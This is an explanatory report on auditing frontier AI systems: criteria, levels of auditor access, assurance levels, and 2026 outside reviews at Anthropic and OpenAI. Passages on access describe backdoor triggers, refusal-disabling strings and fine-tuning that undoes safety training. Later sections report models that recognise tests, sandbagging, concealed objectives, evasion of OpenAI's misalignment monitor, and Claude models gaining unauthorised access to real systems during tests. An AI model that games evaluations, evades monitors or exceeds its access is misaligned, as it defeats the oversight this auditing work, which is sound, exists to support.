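An opinion in any form is only as useful as its criteria. The IAASB lets an auditor presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or if a recognised body of experts issued them after a transparent process and they meet the users' needs. It calls these established criteria. The auditor has to judge the suitability of any other criteria case by case.

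The IAASB also tells auditors to consider who chose the criteria, because an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose them. In AI audits, the party being audited often chooses the criteria, and the auditor has more to decide because few established criteria exist. Generally accepted auditing standards, which Illinois's 2026 law refers to, cover how auditors work and don't supply the missing criteria.

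Four sets of criteria are in use or under discussion, and an opinion under one can't substitute for an opinion under another.

| Criteria | What the examiner looks at | Who wrote them | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | International standards bodies | Certificate |
| SOC 2 | A service provider's controls, at a date or over a period | The American accountants' institute, AICPA | Accountant's opinion |
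| AIUC-1 | The security, safety and reliability of AI agents | An insurance and certification company, with partners | Certificate |
| A developer's safety framework | Whether the developer kept its own policy | The developer | Depends on the engagement |

### Why a certified process can produce an unsafe model

To meet ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, assign responsibility for them, audit itself and correct what it finds. The organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers.

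Suppose Larkmoor's procedure is that a team tests each new model, then a senior manager reviews the results and approves the release in writing. The team tests Finch 3 and finds that it refuses only 70 percent of dangerous requests. The manager reads the report, decides that the commercial benefit justifies the risk, and signs. Larkmoor has followed its procedure, so a certifier who examines the file may find everything in order.

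The certificate still has some value. A company that has to test its models is more likely to notice a dangerous one than a company that doesn't, and the written approval shows who accepted the risk. But it's hard to say how much more likely. Kim and colleagues treat it as widely accepted that a good process improves how a system behaves, and they acknowledge that establishing this rigorously would take long studies across several fields.

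### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

SOC 2 is an examination for companies that handle other organisations' data or run services for them. Accountants assess the company's controls over its information systems against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes these criteria as open for consultation. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its processing.

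A Type 1 report covers the description and design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. If Larkmoor has a rule that departing employees lose their access within a day, a Type 1 auditor checks that the rule exists and is sensible. A Type 2 auditor also takes a sample of people who left during the period and checks when each lost access.

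A Type 2 report would help the hospital decide whether to trust Larkmoor with patients' records, but it wouldn't cover how Finch 2 responds to someone who asks about nerve agents. The auditor judges the controls partly by whether they give reasonable assurance that the company will meet its own commitments to customers, so a company that promises less has a lower standard to meet.

SOC 2 may soon cover more of this. KPMG expects the revised criteria to address emerging technologies such as AI, and the public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is also revising the rules that accountants follow in these examinations. Its drafts would strengthen the provisions on evidence and risk assessment, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026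 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), but the board had issued no final standard by late August.

AIUC-1 applies to AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's record. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created the standard, and Schellman says that the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE helped to develop it. AIUC also sells insurance for agents and accredits the auditors who use the standard. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 would have to consider whether AIUC-1 comes from a recognised body that followed a transparent process and, if not, whether its criteria are suitable anyway.

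Of the three published standards, AIUC-1 comes closest to answering the hospital's question because it includes technical tests of the agent. Sensiba, an audit firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, presents it as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001. Passing means only that the agent met the requirements in the tests that were run. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) claimed more when it added AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry, announcing that buyers could now identify providers that had "demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents".

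In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. Bramwell (2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes new technical tests every quarter.

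The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent. Quarterly tests also partly address changes to the product after the audit. "Comprehensive" is a strong word, though, because business risk is narrower than safety. If an agent helps someone outside the business hurt other outsiders, that is a business risk only to the extent that it also harms the business.

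Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and calls the offering a promising step, but warns that when major risks fall outside an auditor's scope, customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system.

### Auditing a company against its own policy

Many frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests they will run on new models and what they will do if the results are alarming. An auditor can use such a framework as criteria and check whether the developer did what it promised.

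In a hypothetical case, Larkmoor promises in its framework to test for ten kinds of dangerous capability before every release, with outside experts involved in each test. A rival, Tarn AI, promises one test a year, run by its own staff. Larkmoor completes nine of its ten tests on time and Tarn completes its one. Larkmoor's auditor may have to give a qualified opinion, while Tarn gets a clean one. A buyer comparing the two opinions would choose Tarn, which did less testing, and Larkmoor's managers might reasonably decide to promise less next year.

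The IAASB requires criteria to be complete, and it treats specially designed criteria as unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report. These rules offer some protection, because a strict auditor could tell Tarn that its policy is too thin to serve as criteria. But the auditor would have few outside benchmarks for making that judgment about a paying client.

Auditing a developer against its own policy is still useful. The developer often understands its own risks better than anyone else, and a clean opinion gives outsiders grounds to believe that it followed the policy over the period audited. Outsiders must judge separately whether the policy is adequate, which they can do by reading it and comparing it with other developers' policies. An auditor could help by describing in the report what the policy leaves out.

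### A prototype that covers process and behaviour

Kim and colleagues have tried to write criteria that are broader than a process certificate and more substantial than a company's own policy. Their prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of a system's life, from deciding whether it is worth building to monitoring it in use. An interview protocol lists questions for everyone involved, including leaders, developers, end users and the communities that the system affects. A maturity matrix describes best practice at each stage, so that the examiner can grade both how people built the system and how well it works. Finally, a report template borrows from accounting and includes recommendations for improvement.

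The researchers applied the prototype to the document-tagging tool and the housing tool, then interviewed six people who had worked in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process is sound and comprehensive, can be used in different kinds of organisation, and finds problems specific to each system. They also learned that examiners need some flexibility in how they carry it out, and that the timing of the examination within a system's life matters.

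This evidence is encouraging but thin. The people who designed the process also ran the pilots, and the experts gave their impressions of how useful it would be. Two pilots can't show how often the process would miss a serious fault, and the researchers call for larger and longer studies. The process also produces grades and recommendations, unlike the opinions described above. A developer can use these to see what to fix, but a hospital that sees a middling grade for monitoring still has to decide whether to buy.

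### Facebook's privacy assessments

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a favourable opinion even when the examiner is a large accounting firm and a regulator has set the question. In 2011 Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The FTC's final order, in 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and to hire an independent professional to assess it every two years for twenty years. The assessor had to certify that the privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. Facebook hired PwC as the assessor.

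In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the roughly 270,000 people who took it and about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people could have been affected. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. *The Guardian* reported this in December 2015, and Facebook demanded that the data be deleted. It became a worldwide scandal in March 2018.

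PwC gave favourable assessments for both the two years to February 2015, during which Kogan collected the data, and the two years to February 2017, during which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had it. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained a redacted copy of the later report in 2018, many people asked how PwC could have missed the scandal.

PwC's opinion concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated with sufficient effectiveness, in all material respects, judged against the privacy programme that Facebook's management had described. It did not conclude that nobody had misused Facebook's data. The phrase "reasonable assurance" described what the controls provided, so PwC was giving an opinion on controls that were only supposed to work most of the time.

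The choice of criteria mattered too. When Kogan built the quiz, Facebook let outside apps collect data about users' friends, so an assessor who checked whether apps stayed within their permissions could have found nothing wrong with much of the collection. Passing the data on broke Facebook's rules, but an assessor who checked whether the company responded to reports of misuse could have counted Facebook's demand for deletion as a control that worked.

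Misreading was only part of the problem. Two years before the scandal, the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle warned in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016) that in this kind of assessment, the client defines the basis on which the accountants judge it. The lawyer Megan Gray similarly argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that assessors relied heavily on companies' claims about themselves. The FTC seems to have agreed. In 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and a new order that requires assessors to gather their own facts, take samples and run tests, and bars them from relying primarily on management's assertions.

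### The expectation gap

The expectation gap is accountants' term for the difference between what people expect of an audit and what auditors deliver. Brenda Porter divided it into three parts in *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), using a survey in New Zealand to estimate the size of each. She attributed about 34 percent of the gap to unreasonable expectations, which no auditor could meet at an acceptable cost. She attributed about 50 percent to deficient standards, which don't require auditors to meet some reasonable expectations, and about 16 percent to auditors failing to do what the standards require.

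All three may have contributed at Facebook. It was unreasonable to expect a biennial review to rule out any misuse of data by apps on the platform, but reasonable to expect the assessor to use criteria that Facebook hadn't written, which the FTC's order did not require. Outsiders can't easily judge from a redacted report whether PwC also did less than the order required.

In AI audits, each part of the gap needs a different remedy. If the hospital thinks Pell Ashdown's report means that Finch 2 is safe, plainer wording could correct the misunderstanding. But if the hospital reasonably expects someone to have tested disguised requests, somebody has to change the criteria, because plainer wording will only make the omission easier to see.

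The IAASB makes auditors responsible for some misunderstandings of their reports. When a law dictates a report's wording, the auditor must consider whether intended users might misread the conclusion and, if so, whether an explanation would help. If no explanation would be enough, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires them to accept it.

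## What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor can apply even good criteria only to what the company lets it see. If Larkmoor gives Pell Ashdown a login for Finch 2 and nothing else, Pell Ashdown can report how the chatbot answered its questions, but not what Larkmoor trained the model on, who approved the release, or whether the engineers keep a version without safeguards for their own use.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out the usual argument about access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly put questions to them and read the answers. The paper concluded that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access.

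### Querying the system

With black-box access, the auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. This can prove that a fault exists. For example, a single transcript in which Finch 2 explains how to make a nerve agent would be enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because the answers come from the system itself. An auditor who has documents but no access to the system can only review descriptions of it.

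Black-box testing is much weaker evidence that a fault is absent, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose someone tampered with Finch 2's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model stop refusing whenever a message contains a certain nonsense word. Pell Ashdown could send a million dangerous requests without using that word, and Finch 2 might refuse them all.

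Sending more requests also helps less if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites growing evidence that capable models can recognise red-teaming and behave better during it.

### Partial internals and logs

Grey-box access lies between querying a model and having full access to it, but people use the term for different things. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating accidents, uses it to mean records of the model in use, including logs, its standing instructions and traces of its actions. A hospital that runs Larkmoor's model on its own systems might have all those records but not the probabilities.

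Probabilities make rare behaviour much easier to find. A chatbot writes its answer in small pieces and assigns a probability to every possible next piece before picking one. If Finch 2 has one chance in 10,000 of opening with "Certainly" instead of a refusal, Pell Ashdown would need 10,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. With the probabilities, it can read the figure from a single query. Logs serve a different purpose, which is to check whether Finch 2 behaves the same way with customers as it did during the audit.

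A grey-box audit could still miss a string of characters that looks like gibberish to people but switches off the model's refusals. The best methods for finding such strings use gradients, which show how small changes to the input move the model towards the forbidden answer, and calculating them requires the model's weights. An auditor who sees only the model's output probabilities can estimate gradients from many queries, or try strings that work on somebody else's published model. Either approach might succeed, but the auditor could easily run out of time first.

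### Weights and training records

White-box access gives the auditor the weights and everything that happens inside the model as it runs. The auditor can then use gradients, and can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether its developer removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If Finch 2 gives out dangerous recipes after an hour of retraining, its developer had only hidden the knowledge, and anyone who stole the weights could recover it.

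Looking inside a model can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor could train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether a user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model is probably not tracking the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to suit them. This evidence is inconclusive, because the classifier may just be a bad one.

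Access to training records may matter as much to an auditor as access to the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked several teams to find out what was wrong. The teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. That team also had no access to the weights, so the experiment can't show which restriction mattered more.

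The tools for inspecting models are also immature. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. Several techniques for examining the models' internals looked promising only after the researchers knew the answers. An auditor with access to the weights can run more tests but may still miss the fault.

Even from complete knowledge of Finch 2, Pell Ashdown could learn nothing about Larkmoor's other models, or about whether a manager saw a bad test result and released the model anyway.

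### Documents, interviews and computing records

Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access and include training data in it. It lets an auditor judge the company's decisions and shows where to look. If Larkmoor's internal reports show that its staff tested Finch 2 only in English, Pell Ashdown can spend its time on other languages. Interviews help the auditor learn whether people follow the written procedure when a deadline is close.

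An auditor can use computing records to find work that a company hasn't declared. Suppose Larkmoor has 10,000 AI chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its declared training runs and customer services account for 6 million. The other 1.2 million might be idle time and repairs, or they might have gone to a model that Larkmoor hasn't disclosed, so Pell Ashdown has a reason to ask about them.

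This kind of access doesn't show how the system actually behaves. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, concedes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that documents show the intended design, which may differ from what is running. Pell Ashdown could read a faultless description of Larkmoor's filter for chemical weapons requests and never learn that the filter misses requests in Welsh.

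### What has changed since 2024

Some outside evaluators now see a model's written reasoning, and some have had longer to work. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that access was still inconsistent. It also found that companies supplied little information, often in a form evaluators couldn't verify, and that evaluators usually had days instead of weeks. Evaluators had a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025.

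In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they seldom have time to design new ones or to fix and repeat a test that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A longer window causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluators may have tested a version that never went on sale.

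The European code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability and white-box access for the largest jumps. The amount of supporting information would increase at each level.

Competition has made many companies more secretive about their data and designs, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), and this pushes auditors back towards black-box methods. The exceptions are developers that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek. Anyone can examine the internals of those models, though usually without the training data.

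### Right about the part, wrong about the company

An auditor can have excellent access to one thing and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of this "abstraction error", in which someone treats a part as if it were enough to judge the whole.

An auditor may examine only a company's best-behaved system. Larkmoor's Finch 2 has layers of safeguards because the public uses it, while the company's researchers work with an unreleased model that has no refusal training and can edit Larkmoor's code. A clean opinion on Finch 2 would be accurate but would not cover the unreleased model, which is more likely to cause serious harm.

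Configuration drift happens when the model stays the same and the settings around it change. A week after the audit, Larkmoor might loosen a filter because pharmacists keep complaining about it, or let Finch 2 search the web. Either change could alter what a malicious user gets out of the chatbot, even though the auditor examined the same weights.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A user might split a forbidden request into a dozen innocent questions and ask them from a dozen accounts. Finch 2 answers each one properly, and the user combines the answers. Conversely, an alarming model may do little harm behind strong controls, so an auditor who tests only the model could judge the company too harshly.

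Finally, a company may guard the product but not the weights. Larkmoor could check every customer's identity and monitor every conversation, yet keep the weights on a server where hundreds of employees can copy them. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model with no filter and no monitoring. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

Advocates of broader audits want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. That would be hard under current arrangements, which give an auditor a week and a login.

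### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four grades of audit, the AI Assurance Levels, so that a reader can tell how much the auditor saw. Each level adds to the access the auditor has at the level below. The last column gives their expectations in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
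| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous-capability tests, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, past incidents, samples of logs and training data | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
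| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data, full computing records, the right to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, study of model internals, review of major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; entry to sites at short notice | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

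The trust column is probably the most useful one for a relying party. An AAL-1 auditor might catch a careless company but is unlikely to catch a lying one. An AAL-2 audit should expose a company that reports only its best test results, and an AAL-3 audit should expose most attempts at concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where the relying party assumes that the company, or a foreign government, will cheat whenever it can.

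Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though all these estimates are very uncertain. They judged that, as of January 2026, AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible.

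The levels don't match the accountants' terms exactly. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance, and they admit that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. They also describe AAL-1 access as black-box, although it includes the model's reasoning and its raw scores for each possible next word, which they define as grey-box in their glossary. A hospital would do better to ask for a list of what the auditor saw than to ask whether the access was black-box or grey-box.

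### The companies' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". Its members have an interest in limiting access because they would bear the costs and risks of widening it, but their reasons are serious.

Developers limit what auditors can see partly to protect trade secrets. Training data and weights are expensive to produce, and a company can reveal more than it intends. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees enough output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

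Companies worry about security as well. A detailed account of how a filter works would help anyone trying to get past it, so the Forum wants assessors to show they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. A dishonest evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. Some of the information is itself hazardous, since transcripts of a company's own tests for biological weapons risks may discuss particular pathogens.

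Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because developers regularly hire researchers from their rivals. This is a good argument about know-how but a less convincing one about model weights, because each additional person who can copy the weights adds to the risk, however many employees already can.

There is a strong case for keeping the weights and the details of safeguards secret, but withholding the minutes of the meeting that approved a release seems hard to justify, at least from an auditor bound to confidentiality. "Minimum necessary" also leaves open who decides what is necessary. If the company decides, it can choose which conclusions the auditor can reach. Brundage and colleagues would send such disputes to an independent mediator, and want auditors to draw an unfavourable inference when a company refuses access without good reason.

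### Giving access without giving things away

A developer can let an auditor run white-box tests, which use the model's weights, through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access and warn that it is hard to design, because some test results would let the auditor reconstruct the model. In a simple layer of a neural network, for example, the outputs are the inputs multiplied by a grid of weights. If the layer has 4,000 inputs, an auditor who records the inputs and outputs for 4,000 suitably different examples can solve for every weight. The interface has to prevent this while still allowing the tests.

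The auditor could instead go to the company and work in a secure room, on the company's machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors, more than 300 people from about 80 countries, already do something like this. The company can also give auditors accounts that expire, log what each one opens, and divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything.

The usual compromise for documents is redaction. The company publishes a version with passages removed, and the auditor reads the full text and says whether the cuts were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues mention that METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done this for a developer. A company can disclose even less by giving only yes-or-no answers. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could rely on this statement only as far as it trusted OpenAI.

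Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees them, it may train on them, even by accident, and later scores will mean little. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of a way to protect both the questions and the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says this eliminates the old need to expose one or the other. The model and the questions went into an enclave, a part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. Evaluators from Singapore's AI safety institute and from AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and Google did not see their questions.

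The trial is an advance on a 2024 experiment that used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. It also used hardware attestation, one of the methods that Brundage and colleagues list under AAL-4, but it was far from an AAL-4 audit. The evaluators tested one small model on one chip and judged its answers, so they had black-box access with the questions kept secret.

The secrecy was also incomplete. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), the technical report on the trial, says that AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the record of what software was running inside it. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but it still had to put some trust in Google to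 believe that Google couldn't see the questions.

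## Outside reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

AVERI could test Google's model with little access to the company itself. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few outsiders more access, at first by sharing confidential documents and records and later by letting them work in the companies' offices. METR has done most of the work finished so far. It states whether it agrees with a company's argument and why, which is useful evidence, but it doesn't give a level of assurance as an accountant's opinion does.

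### METR's review of a claim about misalignment

In August 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of the risk that its models, as of 15 July, would cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developer did not intend). It rated the risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

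The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims. Two of them are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do much harm unnoticed) and very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that Anthropic has failed to discover. Anthropic supports the claim about undiscovered misalignment with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they could justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. If Anthropic's models recognise tests and behave better in them, however, the record of earlier models and the tests of current ones would both look too good. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

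In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section's argument on behalf of METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Even at the lowest AI Assurance Level, auditors are expected to query the models and interview key staff.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

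Agreement on those grounds may not last long. A model that can't carry out a long secret plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims, but its successor might be able to carry one out. METR published the review on 20 October, three months after the date Anthropic's estimate covered. An insurer who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that the main reason for agreeing might not apply to the next model.

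### What the public version left out

Anthropic monitors how its staff and systems use its models by automatically reviewing records afterwards and by blocking certain actions. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Redactions can mislead readers even when everything published is true. Suppose a fictional company, Larkmoor, publishes a test in which its monitor caught 95 of 100 staged attempts to steal data. It redacts its account of a real attempt that went unnoticed for a month, because the details would help future thieves. Readers will trust the monitor too much because they see only how it handled staged attempts.

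METR told readers that the withheld evidence was a reason to have less confidence in Anthropic's monitoring, though readers can't tell how much less. Nobody could have worked this out from the public report, which is a good argument for having an outsider read the full one.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after its feedback but did not alter their conclusions. The published criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it. But a company with a veto could also block a harsher review, and readers might never learn that it existed.

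A company can also respond by changing its report. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated research. The updated version took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, and METR explained how the two differed. Readers could therefore see how the planned changes affected METR's judgement.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

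In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed evaluators in the company. An embedded evaluator works for another organisation but has access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training and talk to the people making decisions about it.

The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, working through its AI business Faculty on tasks including red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admitted that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

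Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The six-person team has company hardware and workspace, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

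Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a "high-access" assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to reveal that it had accepted redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

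The October reviewers had read one document, and readers could see everything they wrote about it. In November METR had seen far more, so its judgement deserves more weight, but readers were less able to check it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion, so readers lose more by taking METR's word for it than they would if the evidence had been clear-cut.

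METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, shows how much a conclusion can depend on the criterion. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review therefore reassures a relying party about the danger from the models in July, but not about whether Anthropic noticed any crossing of the threshold in time.

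Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the reviewers read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others of similar severity.

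### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the agreements a pilot. OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

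The terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, as a comparison with the two OpenAI pilots that have published the most detail makes clear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, close to what the company's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests; past transcripts; safety case documents |
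| Publication | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Company can remove sensitive information; METR can disclose that it did | Company can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Company can request removal of non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

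Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. It will work on at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it, so the public report will leave out a model that may be riskier than the released ones. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will therefore see findings that outsiders such as hospitals and investors can't. Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any further access, but it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

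METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have only provisionally agreed on a further assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's work looks less like an audit. Its researchers will study model internals to help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own staff, though they will also publish some findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work. A relying party should find out how independently Goodfire operates before treating its findings as third-party evidence.

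None of these four pilots could have been complete by early December. Transluce's runs into January 2027, and Apollo's four months, counted from the announcement, end in March 2027. METR has, however, finished some earlier work. It reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as did a METR employee in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March 2026.

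### What Apollo can test and publish

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI. They are looking for "subversion", which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. OpenAI has set out four claims for them to assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to attempt subversion.
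- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The last claim affects how much the others prove. A search by Apollo that finds no attempts in the records of internal use is reassuring only if an attempt would have left recognisable traces in the model's reasoning. A model that could plan without writing its plan down would leave the same record as one that had never tried. The claim about internal use also depends on OpenAI having kept complete records and shared the relevant ones, since its agreement gives Apollo "selected" material.

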